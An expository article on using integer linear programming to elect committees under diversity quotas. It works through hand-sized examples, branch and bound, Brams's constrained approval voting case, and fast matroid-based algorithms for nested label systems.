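# Integer linear programming for electing committees under diversity quotas

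## Committees, quotas and integer programs

Electing a committee under diversity quotas means choosing a fixed number of candidates so that the group has as much support as possible while including enough members of certain categories, such as women, people under 30 or residents of each region. The problem belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, but the usual way of solving it comes from optimisation. The same mathematics applies to party primaries, citizens' assemblies and the allocation of public housing.

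A committee here is a set of k candidates. A label is a category to which a candidate belongs, and a quota sets a minimum, a maximum or both for the number of committee members with a given label. A committee is feasible if it meets every quota.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

Five candidates stand for three seats. The rules require at least one woman and at least one junior member.

| Candidate | Gender | Seniority | Votes |
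|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | senior | 50 |
| B | man | senior | 45 |
| C | man | junior | 40 |
| D | woman | senior | 30 |
| E | woman | junior | 20 |

Without quotas, A, B and C win with 135 votes between them, but none of them is a woman. Giving C's seat to D, the more popular of the two women, removes the only junior. Giving the seat to E instead meets both quotas, because E is both a woman and a junior. This keeps the two most popular candidates, A and B, and the committee has 115 votes. However, A, C and D also meet both quotas and have 120 votes, because C and D together bring 70 while B and E bring 65.

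There are only ten possible committees, few enough to check by hand. {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} fail a quota, and none of the other eight exceeds 120. Checking every committee becomes laborious in larger elections, with about 21 million possible committees for 17 seats and 28 candidates, and more than 10²⁰ for 20 seats and 100 candidates.

### The general program

Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) set out the problem in general form in *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*. Each candidate c has a set of labels. In the simplest version, each candidate also has a weight w_c, and the committee's score is additive, meaning that it is the sum of its members' weights. The weights can be vote totals or Borda points, where each voter ranks all m candidates and gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second and so on.

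To turn this into a program, give each candidate a variable x_c that equals 1 if the candidate is on the committee and 0 otherwise. For each label g, let a_g be the lower limit and b_g the upper limit.

```
maximise     sum of w_c x_c over all candidates
subject to   sum of x_c over all candidates = k
             a_g ≤ sum of x_c over candidates with label g ≤ b_g,  for each g
             x_c = 0 or 1,  for each c
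```

This is an integer linear program (ILP), which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, using variables that must be whole numbers. The formulation goes back to work on constrained approval voting between 1990 and 1993. The rows for the five candidates are as follows.

```
maximise     50x_A + 45x_B + 40x_C + 30x_D + 20x_E
size         x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E = 3
women        1 ≤ x_D + x_E ≤ 3
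juniors      1 ≤ x_C + x_E ≤ 3
men          0 ≤ x_A + x_B + x_C ≤ 3
seniors      0 ≤ x_A + x_B + x_D ≤ 3
choices      x_A, x_B, x_C, x_D, x_E = 0 or 1
```

The limits of 0 and 3 have no effect in a committee of three, so in practice one would leave out the last two label rows and keep only the lower limits for women and juniors.

Votes enter the integer program only as totals. Evéquoz, Rochel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* that the difficulty of the computation therefore does not depend on the number of voters. An election with a million voters and 30 candidates is no harder to solve than one with a hundred voters and the same 30 candidates.

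### How a solver finds the best committee and proves it

A solver is general-purpose software for such programs; CPLEX and Gurobi are two common ones. It starts from the LP relaxation, which is the same program except that x_c may take any value from 0 to 1. Such linear programs are easy to solve even when they are large. Every valid committee is also a feasible solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum is an upper bound on the best committee's score.

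For the five candidates the relaxation already has a whole-number optimum, A, C and D with 120. (With ordinary quotas on two category systems, meaning two sets of labels such as gender and seniority of which each candidate carries at most one apiece, this always works.) The solver also supplies multipliers for the rows, and these amount to a short proof that nothing beats 120. For any permissible values of the variables,

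```
50x_A + 45x_B + 40x_C + 30x_D + 20x_E
   ≤  45(x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E) + 5x_A − 15(x_D + x_E) − 5(x_C + x_E)
```

because the coefficients on the right come to 50, 45, 40, 30 and 25. The first bracket equals 3, x_A is at most 1, and each of the last two brackets is at least 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most 135 + 5 − 15 − 5 = 120. That is a certificate of optimality: a losing candidate can check it with a pencil, without trusting the software or repeating the search. The multipliers 15 and 5 have a meaning too. Without the quota for women the best committee would have 15 more votes (A, B, C), and without the quota for juniors 5 more (A, B, D).

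Adding a third category system can make the optimum of the relaxation fractional. Suppose that C and D live in the same town and that the town may have at most one member, which adds the constraint x_C + x_D ≤ 1. The old winner is no longer feasible. The relaxation now has an optimal value of 117.5, with x_A = 1 and x_B = x_C = x_D = x_E = 1/2. This solution does not define a committee, but its value still bounds the integer optimum.

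The solver now branches on a variable with a fractional value, say x_C, by solving the relaxation twice, once with x_C = 0 and once with x_C = 1.

- With x_C = 0, E is the only junior left, and the optimum is A, B, E with 115.
- With x_C = 1, the town's limit excludes D, so E must fill the quota for women, and the optimum is A, C, E with 110.

The first branch has produced a real committee with 115 votes. No committee in the second branch can exceed 110, so the solver discards that branch, which is the bounding step. The winner is A, B, E, the repair that fell short of the optimum before the town rule was added. The certificate now consists of the two branches, which together cover every case, and a bound for each.

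In larger problems a branch often has a fractional optimum too, and the solver splits it again, so the branches form a tree. As it searches, the solver keeps track of the best committee found so far and the highest bound among the open branches. The gap is the difference between that bound and the committee's vote total. When the gap reaches zero, the committee is optimal. If somebody stops the run early, the committee's total is below the optimum by at most the gap.

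Modern solvers also add cuts, which are extra rows that every whole-number solution satisfies and the current fractional one violates. In the example, adding the rows for women and juniors and subtracting the row for the town gives 2x_E ≥ 1. Since x_E is 0 or 1, it must be 1. With the row x_E ≥ 1 added, solving the relaxation gives A, B, E without branching.

The method predates its use in elections. Cook (2012) traces branch and bound, as a system of proof, to a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who described the components but left their use to the judgement of the person solving the problem. Doig and Land (1960), in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems*, turned the components into an algorithm that needs no such judgement. According to *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023), their approach is still the only one available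 for generic programs that mix whole-number and fractional variables.

### Which requirements fit into the program

Bredereck and colleagues motivate their model with an invitation list for a research meeting on AI and economics. The organisers want at least 30% junior researchers, at least 40% women, a majority working on AI, some economists (but only senior ones), and guests from at least three continents and ten countries. Only some of these wishes are quotas in the sense above, but all of them can be expressed in an integer program. The table shows the translation for a meeting of 25, with a few similar requirements added.

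| Requirement | Rows | New variables |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30% juniors | juniors ≥ 8 | none |
| At least as many women as men | women − men ≥ 0 | none |
| At least half of the economists are women | 2 × (women economists) − economists ≥ 0 | none |
| All economists are senior | x_c = 0 for each junior economist c | none |
| An even number of juniors | juniors = 2y | a whole number y |
| At least three continents | y_r ≤ members from continent r, for each r; sum of y_r ≥ 3 | y_r = 0 or 1 for each continent |
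| At least 8 juniors or at least 12 women | juniors ≥ 8z; women ≥ 12(1 − z) | z = 0 or 1 |

Percentage quotas are linear constraints because the committee's size is fixed. For example, 30% of 25 members is 7.5, which rounds up to 8. Multiplying out the fraction also makes a quota linear when it applies to a share of a varying total, such as the share of women among the economists.

The rule about economists is easy to express in an integer program, since it only removes the junior economists from the pool. Bredereck and colleagues mention it as a more involved constraint because it concerns two labels at once, and they concentrate on constraints that treat each label separately. A softer version, which allows a junior economist only if a senior one is also chosen, needs no new variable. For each junior economist c, x_c must be no greater than the number of senior economists on the list.

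Counting continents is different, because a second guest from Europe doesn't increase the count. The binary variable y_r can equal 1 only if someone from continent r is on the list, and at least three of these variables must equal 1. Williams includes logical conditions of this kind among the standard modelling techniques in *The Formulation and Solution of Discrete Optimisation Models*.

Some of these additions make the program harder to solve, such as the rule that the number of juniors must be even. In the relaxation y may be a fraction, so it can always equal half the number of juniors, and the constraint excludes nothing. The solver then has to enforce the rule through branching and cuts. With the original five candidates and no town rule, requiring an even number of juniors and at least one would force both C and E onto the committee. The best score would drop from 120 to 110, but the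 relaxation would still give 120.

### Whether a committee exists, and which one is best

The votes determine which feasible committee has the highest score, but not whether a feasible committee exists. Before anyone votes, an organiser can therefore check whether one exists by running the same program with every weight set to zero. Evéquoz and colleagues recommend this as a test of whether the pool of candidates is diverse enough. If it isn't, the organisers can recruit more widely or relax the quotas in an order announced beforehand.

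Having enough candidates with each label does not guarantee that a committee can meet all the quotas together. Suppose the three-member committee must have two women, two juniors and one of A and B. The pool contains only two women and two juniors, along with both A and B, so each quota can be met separately. But meeting the first two quotas requires C, D and E, who fill all three seats, and the last quota would need a fourth.

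Bredereck and colleagues point out that any method that finds the best feasible committee also determines whether one exists, so optimising is at least as hard as checking feasibility. If checking feasibility is intractable for some kind of quota, so is finding the best committee.

Two feasible committees can tie for the highest score, and a solver will normally return only one of them. To check for a tie, one can exclude the winner and solve again. In the original case, the row x_A + x_C + x_D ≤ 2 excludes only the committee A, C, D, and the next best score is 115, so the winner is unique. Evéquoz and colleagues propose that the participants agree in advance on how to break a tie, either by drawing lots or by holding a second round of voting between the tied committees.

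### NP-hardness and approximation

Solving integer linear programs is in general NP-hard, and so is electing a committee under many kinds of quota. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that tens of thousands of problems either all have polynomial-time algorithms or all lack them. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any of them or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

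NP-hard problems do not necessarily take exponential time to solve. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, required roughly exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted this assumption, known as the exponential-time hypothesis, by publishing an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than exponential, though still far slower than polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the result does not carry over to NP problems in general, because rewriting another problem as 3-SAT can increase the number of variables too much.

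NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, and real elections are seldom that hard. Lackner and Skowron (2023), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, warn against concluding that NP-hard voting rules are impractical. They argue that NP-hardness instead makes it necessary to find out how large an election the available methods can handle. Evéquoz and colleagues solved each district of a Swiss primary in less than a second. They expect an answer within about an hour for up to ten or so criteria, and advise organisers to run simulations beforehand.

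When finding an exact answer takes too long, the usual substitute is an approximation algorithm. Such an algorithm has an approximation ratio of 0.9, for example, if it returns a solution with at least 90% of the optimal score on every possible input. A good result on one input is therefore weak evidence of a high ratio. The repair that kept A and B and added E reached 115 of 120 votes, or 96%, but if A, B, C and D had 50 votes each and E had none, the same repair would reach 100 of a possible 150, or 67%.

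An approximation ratio also depends on whether one measures a committee's score or its shortfall from the highest conceivable score. Lackner and Skowron give the example of a best committee that achieves 95% of that maximum. An algorithm with a ratio of one half might return a committee at 47.5%, while an algorithm that at most doubles the shortfall would return one at 90% or better.

For an election with binding results, even a good approximation ratio may not be enough. Evéquoz and colleagues passed over an earlier approximation method partly because it could leave out a candidate who belongs to the optimal committee, and partly because it was often randomised, so the same ballots could produce different winners. With quotas, even finding a committee that satisfies them all can be NP-hard. In such cases, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio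 without sometimes violating quotas, because its output would settle whether a committee can meet every quota.

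## Constrained approval voting, 1990 to 1993

The use of integer programming for committees with quotas grew out of a consulting job. A professional association asked Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, to advise it on electing its governing board. Some members thought that certain groups held too many seats and others too few, and that this biased the association's policies. *Constrained Approval Voting* (Brams, 1990) describes the case without naming the association.

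Each member belonged to a region and a specialty, and both mattered for representation. Brams's simplified version has two regions, A and B, and three specialties, X, Y and Z. Region and specialty are two category systems, and each pairing of a region with a specialty, such as AX, is a label combination. Brams calls these combinations cells because they can be laid out in a table.

### Slate engineering and the approval ballot

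Under the old system, a nominating committee drew up a slate with about twice as many candidates as open seats. Members had to vote for exactly as many candidates as there were seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. The committee used the slate to steer the result. If AX already had too many of the seats that were not up for election, the committee might nominate little-known candidates from AX, who were less likely to win. This "slate engineering" was informal and had sometimes failed, which was one reason the association looked for a more dependable method.

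Brams began by proposing approval voting, which lets voters support as many candidates as they like. Members had told him that many of their colleagues knew enough to make only two or three intelligent choices. When the rules required six votes, the less informed often followed casual advice from senior members. Approval voting removes that requirement, but it doesn't protect small groups, because members of the largest cell might concentrate their votes on their own candidates and take too many seats. Brams therefore added limits on how many candidates could win from each category, and called the combination constrained approval voting.

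### From percentages to whole seats

Brams's example has six open seats. The table gives each cell's share of the membership, with the target number of seats in brackets. The target is the share multiplied by six.

| Region | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% (1.62) | 16% (0.96) | 17% (1.02) | 60% (3.60) |
| B | 21% (1.26) | 9% (0.54) | 10% (0.60) | 40% (2.40) |
| Total | 48% (2.88) | 25% (1.50) | 27% (1.62) | 100% (6.00) |

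In practice the targets also depend on who is staying on the board. Suppose half the seats are up for election each year, and AY, with 16% of the members, holds 24% of the continuing seats. Its target for the new seats then falls to 8%, to bring its share of the whole board to 16%, and the targets for underrepresented cells rise.

A board of six cannot match fractional targets exactly. Brams narrowed the possible allocations in three steps. He rounded the totals down, then rounded them up, and then rounded the individual cells both ways.

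The first step sets minimum totals of 3 seats for region A, 2 for region B, 2 for specialty X, and 1 each for specialties Y and Z. The specialty minimums fill four of the six seats, and there are six ways to distribute the other two among the specialties. Each distribution allows several ways to divide the seats between the regions. If X has 4 seats and Y and Z have 1 each, for example, region A can get 3 seats in four ways and 4 seats in four ways, which makes 8 allocations. The six distributions together give 65 allocations.

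The second step sets maximum totals of 4 and 3 for the regions and 3, 2 and 2 for the specialties. The regional maximums change nothing because B must have at least 2 of the six seats, which already limits A to 4, and the same reasoning limits B to 3. The specialty maximums rule out three of the six cases, leaving 35 allocations.

| Seats for X, Y, Z | With minimum totals | With maximum totals too | With cell limits too |
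|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| All | 65 | 35 | 10 |

The last step requires each cell's number of seats to be its target rounded down or up. AX, AZ and BX therefore get 1 or 2 seats each, while AY, BY and BZ get 0 or 1. AX, AZ and BX are each sure of one seat, and the other three seats must go to three different cells, since no cell can gain more than one. There are 20 ways to choose those three cells from the six, but the totals exclude half of them.

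- X already has 2 seats and may have at most 3, so AX and BX cannot both gain one.
- Z already has 1 seat and may have at most 2, so AZ and BZ cannot both gain one.
- Y has no seat yet, so at least one of AY and BY must gain one.
- The three extra seats cannot all go to the same region.

If each specialty gains one seat, there are eight ways to assign the seats to regions. Excluding the two that put all three seats in one region leaves six. If Y gains two seats, the third goes to AX, BX, AZ or BZ, which adds four more ways, for a total of 10.

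Each of these 10 allocations is a controlled rounding, which rounds every cell and total up or down so that the rounded cells still add up to the rounded totals. As Brams notes, Cox and Ernst showed in 1982 that every two-way table has a controlled rounding. A table with three or more dimensions may not have one.

### Why a rounding formula does not settle it

If the association wants a formula to fix the number of seats for each cell, the formula must select one of the ten remaining allocations. Brams tried criteria from the theory of apportionment, which deals with dividing whole seats in proportion to population or votes. A natural criterion is consistency, which requires that a cell with a higher target never receive fewer seats than one with a lower target, and that the same hold among the regions and among the specialties. Only two of the ten allocations satisfy this for the cells.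 One gives one seat to every cell, and the other gives two to AX, none to BY and one to each of the rest.

The Hamilton method selects the second of these. It gives each cell the whole-number part of its target, then awards the remaining seats to the cells with the largest fractions. Here the whole-number parts account for three seats, and the other three go to AY (0.96), AX (0.62) and BZ (0.60). Applying the method separately to the regions and specialties gives totals that agree with the cells.

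A slight change in the membership can break this agreement between the rounded cells and the rounded totals. In Brams's second example, the cells' targets are 1.80, 0.60 and 1.14 in region A and 1.08, 0.72 and 0.66 in region B. Hamilton's method gives A's cells 2, 0 and 1 seats and B's cells 1 each, so each region gets 3. But applying the same method to the regional targets, 3.54 and 2.46, gives A 4 seats and B 2.

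Even consistency can be impossible. Brams shows this with two regions, two specialties and three seats:

| | First specialty | Second specialty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.56 |
| Second region | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| Total | 1.53 | 1.47 | 3.00 |

Consistency among the cells requires one seat for every cell except the one with 0.63. The first specialty then gets one seat and the second gets two, although the first has the higher target. In another of his examples, with three rows and three columns, the same requirement gives two seats to a row whose target is only 0.98.

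Brams knew of more technical criteria for choosing among controlled roundings, but thought they had no basis in fundamental principles of fair representation. He concluded that any of the ten was good enough, since each brings every cell, region and specialty within one seat of its target, and that the voters could choose among them.

### Approval votes choose the allocation

Under constrained approval voting, the association first decides which allocations are admissible. The winning committee is the one with the most total approval votes among those with an admissible allocation. Within each cell, the candidates with the most votes take the cell's seats.

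Suppose that 12 candidates stand for the six seats, with these approval votes:

| Cell | Votes for each candidate |
|---|---|
| AX | 100, 90, 85 |
| AY | 40, 35 |
| AZ | 75, 65 |
| BX | 55, 45 |
| BY | 70, 30 |
| BZ | 60 |

All ten controlled roundings give at least one seat each to AX, AZ and BX, so the leading candidate in each is certain to win. These three candidates have 230 votes in total, and the other three seats remain undecided.

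| Cells that gain the other three seats | Seats in A (X, Y, Z) | Seats in B (X, Y, Z) | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX, AZ, BY | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 455 |
| AX, BY, BZ | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 450 |
| AX, AY, BY | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 430 |
| AX, AY, BZ | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 420 |
| AZ, BX, BY | 1, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 410 |
| AY, AZ, BY | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 405 |
| AY, BY, BZ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 400 |
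| AY, BX, BY | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 385 |
| AY, AZ, BX | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 380 |
| AY, BX, BZ | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 375 |

The Hamilton allocation comes fourth, with 420 votes. The winning allocation gives no seats to AY, whose target was almost a full seat, and one seat to BY, whose target was about half a seat. An apportionment formula would be unlikely to produce this result, which occurs because BY has a popular candidate and AY doesn't. Brams considered this flexibility an advantage because it lets the members decide who represents a cell and, within limits, how many representatives it has.

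Brams acknowledged that how much freedom they should have is a value judgement, and he considered both the set of 10 and the set of 35 acceptable. With the larger set, the best committee in the example has 480 votes, because the third AX candidate can win and BX can go without a seat. With no limits, the top six candidates have 485 votes, and five of them come from region A.

The set of 35 guarantees the regional and specialty totals but does not guarantee any particular cell a seat. One of its allocations gives no seats to AX, the largest cell, and three to BX. Brams thought the set of 65 was too loose because one of its allocations gives AX four seats. He calculated this as 122% above a target of 1.80, but that is the target for AX in his second example. The correct target is 1.62, which makes the excess 147%.

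### An integer program in place of the list

Brams knew of systematic ways to list the admissible allocations, but no efficient one. He could list them by hand for the two-by-three table, and the association used spreadsheets when it divided its membership more finely. An integer program makes the list unnecessary. Let x_c be the yes-or-no variable for candidate c, as before, and let v_c be the candidate's approval votes. Let A be the sum of x_c over the candidates from region A, AX the sum over those in cell AX, and so on. The program is as follows.

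```
maximise     sum of v_c x_c over all candidates
seats        sum of x_c over all candidates = 6
regions      3 ≤ A ≤ 4,    2 ≤ B ≤ 3
specialties  2 ≤ X ≤ 3,    1 ≤ Y ≤ 2,    1 ≤ Z ≤ 2
cells        1 ≤ AX ≤ 2,   0 ≤ AY ≤ 1,   1 ≤ AZ ≤ 2
             1 ≤ BX ≤ 2,   0 ≤ BY ≤ 1,   0 ≤ BZ ≤ 1
choices      x_c = 0 or 1,  for each c
```

This is the general program from the previous section, with each cell treated as one more label. Removing the limits on cells gives the set of 35, and also removing the upper limits on specialties gives the set of 65. Brams therefore left the association to choose which constraints to include.

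The program also grows slowly, with one row for the number of seats and one for each region, specialty and cell. Five regions and six specialties need only 42 rows, however many allocations those rows permit. As with other quotas on two category systems, the LP relaxation has a whole-number optimum if the slate has enough candidates in each cell. Because the fractional targets satisfy every limit, this also explains why a controlled rounding always exists in two dimensions.

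For the 12 candidates above, one can check the program's answer without the list of ten by using only two of its limits, at most two seats for AX and at least one for BX. The best BX candidate has 55 votes, and the best five others with no more than two from AX have 100, 90, 75, 70 and 65, for a total of 455. This committee also satisfies all the other limits, so adding them cannot change the result.

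Credit for the formulation goes to Richard Potthoff, who in 1990 wrote the report *Use of Linear Programming for Constrained Approval Voting* at North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University. The "linear programming" in the title may include integer programming, which Potthoff and Brams (1998), in *Proportional Representation*, call a type of linear programming. Potthoff also had practical experience of election reform. He had chaired the elections committee of the American Statistical Association and brought approval voting to its attention (Brams and Fishburn 2003, *Going from Theory to Practice*).

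Three years later, Straszak, Libura and colleagues (1993), in *Computer-assisted constrained approval voting*, followed Potthoff in treating the problem as an integer program and discussed some of its computational aspects. They cite two earlier works by their co-author Jarosław Sikorski on surrogate constraints, including their use in branch and bound. A surrogate constraint is a weighted sum of several constraints. The paper's numerical example shows how the Polish Academy of Sciences could use the procedure to elect the members of its Committee for Organization and Management Sciences.

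### Why the association said no

The association never adopted constrained approval voting and kept slate engineering instead. The decision lay with an election reform committee that made recommendations to the board. Most of the committee thought that dividing the association into regional and specialty categories would violate its "unitary philosophy", because they wanted members to see the association as a single body. The committee saw approval voting without the categories as a secondary issue and did not want it.

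Brams thought the way the decision was made had also affected the outcome. He had designed the system with a subcommittee of about five people, but the full committee had about ten more members, who knew the work mainly from written reports. He had two hours to present and discuss the proposal, and did not complain of unfair treatment. But he suspected that the members new to it did not fully appreciate its advantages over slate engineering, which had worked fairly well. The committee had already considered and rejected other voting systems, so most members felt they had given the alternatives a proper hearing. Some people grumbled about the board's make-up, but there was no crisis to force a change.

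This is the proposer's explanation of his defeat, but it fits what happened elsewhere. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted approval voting in 1987, a year after an outside candidate came within 242 votes of winning its presidential election. Looking back on several such campaigns, Brams and Fishburn concluded that election reform probably always needs influential supporters inside the organisation.

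The committee's main objection was to categorising candidates at all, and better mathematics would not have answered it. Yet slate engineering also required the nominating committee to sort candidates by region and specialty before the ballot went out. Brams would instead have printed each candidate's categories on the ballot and made the limits part of the rules.

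## Quotas that can be solved quickly

The difficulty of finding the best committee depends mainly on how the labels overlap. For additive scores, Bredereck and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for quotas on one or two systems of nested labels. These cover Brams's table of regions and specialties, as well as gender combined with countries and continents.

### Nested labels

Labels are nested if any two of them either have no candidates in common or one contains the other. Countries and continents are nested labels, since every candidate from France also counts as European. A category system is the special case in which no label contains another, so countries and continents together do not form one.

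Bredereck and colleagues illustrate nested labels with five candidates from four countries on two continents. The table adds invented votes and place names to their example.

| Candidate | Country | Continent | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | France | Europe | 60 |
| Q | France | Europe | 50 |
| R | Spain | Europe | 10 |
| S | Japan | Asia | 40 |
| T | India | Asia | 30 |

Suppose the committee has three seats and must include at least one member from Spain and at most two from Europe. The labels form a tree, with the whole pool at the top, continents below it and countries at the bottom. The committee's size acts as a quota of exactly three on the whole pool.

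### Checking whether a committee exists

An algorithm can check whether any committee meets the quotas by starting with the countries and working upwards. For each label, it calculates the smallest and largest number of members who can have that label without breaking a quota on it or on any label inside it.

A country's minimum is its lower limit, and its maximum is the smaller of its upper limit and its number of candidates. A continent's minimum is the larger of its own lower limit and the sum of its countries' minimums. Its maximum is the smaller of its own upper limit and the sum of its countries' maximums.

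| Label | Range before its own quota | Its own quota | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 to 2 | none | 0 to 2 |
| Spain | 0 to 1 | at least 1 | 1 |
| Europe | 1 to 3 | at most 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Japan | 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| India | 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| Asia | 0 to 2 | none | 0 to 2 |
| Whole pool | 1 to 4 | exactly 3 | 3 |

If any label's minimum exceeds its maximum, no feasible committee exists. Otherwise one does, because every whole number within a range can be reached by starting from the minimums and adding members one at a time wherever a label is below its maximum. Candidates who have a continent's label but no country's need an extra label of their own, with no quota, so that the sums include them.

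The check takes O(|C| + |L|) time, so its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of candidates |C| plus the number of labels |L|.

### The greedy rule

The best committee is almost as easy to find. An algorithm can go through the candidates from the most votes to the fewest and add each one if some feasible committee contains that candidate and everyone chosen so far.

A simple way to test this is to keep a feasible committee in reserve that contains everyone chosen so far. A new candidate passes if they are already in the reserve committee, or if they can, without breaking a quota, replace one of its members who has not yet been chosen. In the example, the reserve committee can start as R, S and T.

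| Candidate | Votes | Test | Result | Reserve committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | can replace T | added | P, R, S |
| Q | 50 | replacing R leaves nobody from Spain; replacing S makes three Europeans | rejected | P, R, S |
| S | 40 | already in reserve | added | P, R, S |
| T | 30 | replacing R leaves nobody from Spain | rejected | P, R, S |
| R | 10 | already in reserve | added | P, R, S |

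The winners are P, S and R, with 110 votes, and no other feasible committee has more than 100. The rule never has to reconsider a rejected candidate, because adding members only makes the committee harder to complete. It runs in O(k²|C||L| + |C| log |C|) time, where the last term is for sorting the candidates.

### Why the greedy rule finds the best committee

Greedy rules often fail, because a popular early choice can rule out a better combination later. This one succeeds because the groups that have a feasible completion form a matroid. A matroid is a family of sets, called independent sets, with three properties:

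- The empty set is independent.
- Every subset of an independent set is independent.
- If S and T are independent and S is larger, then T remains independent after gaining some element of S that it lacked.

If a feasible committee exists, the groups that can be extended to one clearly satisfy the first two properties. The third, the exchange property, depends on the labels being nested. Bredereck and colleagues take it from Yu Yokoi's 2017 work on stable matchings with lower quotas.

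The exchange property gives a short proof that no feasible committee has more total votes than the greedy one. Let g₁, g₂, …, g_k be the greedy committee and h₁, h₂, …, h_k any other feasible committee, both listed from most votes to fewest. Suppose that for some position j, h_j has more votes than g_j. The group h₁, …, h_j is larger than the group g₁, …, g_{j−1}, so by the exchange property some h_i from the larger group can join the smaller one. Since h_i has at least as many votes as h_j, it has more than g_j. The greedy rule would therefore have reached h_i before g_j and added it, which is a contradiction.

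The greedy committee is therefore at least as strong as any other feasible committee in every position and in total. *Lecture 10* (Goemans and Kim, 2009) presents the same rule for finding the heaviest independent set in any matroid.

With a single nested system, therefore, only the ranking of the candidates matters. P, S and R would win whether Q had 41 votes or 59. Adding a second system can make the margins matter too.

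### Rules such as "an even number"

Some rules do not set a range. Suppose the only rule in the example is that the number of members from Asia must be even. The greedy rule adds P and Q, then has to reject S and T because either would be the only Asian member. It ends with P, Q and R, who together have 120 votes, although P, S and T have 130. The range check also fails, because 1 lies between 0 and 2 but is not permitted.

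When the labels form one nested system, Bredereck and colleagues handle such rules by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and combines the stored results. For each label and each possible number of members with that label, the algorithm stores the best score achievable while meeting the rules on that label and the labels inside it. It stores a dash if no choice of that many members meets those rules.

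| Label | 0 members | 1 member | 2 members | 3 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 60 | 110 | – |
| Spain | 0 | 10 | – | – |
| Europe | 0 | 60 | 110 | 120 |
| Asia, before the rule | 0 | 40 | 70 | – |
| Asia, after the rule | 0 | – | 70 | – |

A country's entry is the total votes of its most popular candidates. For a continent, the algorithm tries every way to divide the members among the countries and keeps the one with the most votes. For example, two Europeans could be P and Q with 110 votes or P and R with 70. After including all the countries, it deletes the numbers of members that the continent's own rule forbids.

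Three seats can now go to three Europeans, with 120 votes in total, or to one European and two Asians, with 60 + 70 = 130. With more than two continents, the algorithm combines them one at a time. It runs in O(|L|²k² + |C| log |C|) time, and checking feasibility alone takes O(|L|²k²). The algorithm can allow arbitrary permitted numbers only in a single nested system, because they make the problem NP-hard with just two category systems.

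### Two nested systems and alternating paths

With ordinary lower and upper limits, two nested systems can still be solved quickly, but the greedy rule no longer works. In the opening example, where a three-member committee had to include a woman and a junior, the rule would choose A (50 votes) and B (45). Only E could then complete the committee, giving a total of 115 votes, while A, C and D have 120. The exchange property fails here because neither C nor D can join A and B, even though A, C and D form a larger group.

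The gender quotas on their own, however, define one matroid, and the seniority quotas define another. A committee of k members is feasible exactly when it is independent in both. Goemans (2009) explains in *Lecture notes on matroid intersection* that many problems that cannot be expressed with a single matroid can be expressed as the intersection of two.

The matroid intersection algorithm also builds the committee one member at a time, but it can undo earlier choices. Suppose it has chosen A and B and needs a third member.

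- E can join under both sets of quotas, which adds 20 votes.
- D can join under the gender quotas. Under the seniority quotas the last seat must go to a junior, so D can only replace B.
- C can join under the seniority quotas. Under the gender quotas the last seat must go to a woman, so C can only replace B.

Adding C and D and removing B therefore satisfies both sets of quotas. This gains 40 + 30 − 45 = 25 votes, more than adding E would, and gives the optimal committee A, C, D.

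The sequence D, B, C is an alternating path: candidates who enter alternate with members who leave. Any such path starts with an outsider who can join under one system and ends with an outsider who can join under the other. In between, each member who leaves makes room for one neighbour on the path under the first system and for the other neighbour under the second. To find the best committee, the algorithm picks a path with the largest gain and, among those, one with the fewest steps, so that the replacements don't interfere with one another. If no path exists while the committee has fewer than k members, no feasible committee exists.

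Bredereck and colleagues give a running time of O(k²|C|³|L|) for checking feasibility and O(k|C|³ + k³|C|²|L|) for finding the best committee. Since k is at most |C|, the second bound is never of a higher order than the first, and it covers both tasks because finding the best committee also shows whether a feasible one exists. For 20 seats, 100 candidates and 10 labels, the second bound is about 820 million steps, up to a constant factor, which is a tiny fraction of the number of possible committees.

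Matroid intersection also provides a short proof when no committee exists. For any division of the candidates into two groups, no committee can be larger than the most members the first system permits from one group plus the most the second system permits from the other. Goemans states the theorem that, for some division, this sum equals the largest possible committee size.

In the earlier example, three seats had to include two women, two juniors and one of A and B. The two women and one of A and B fill all the seats, leaving none for C. The quota for juniors requires both C and E, which leaves at most two seats for the four candidates other than C. Together, these limits allow at most 0 + 2 = 2 seats to be filled, but the committee needs three. An organiser can show this calculation to anyone who doubts that the quotas conflict.

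### Why the LP relaxation gives whole numbers

With two nested systems, the LP relaxation of the usual integer program has a whole-number optimum. A solver can therefore stop without branching, and nobody has to program the alternating paths.

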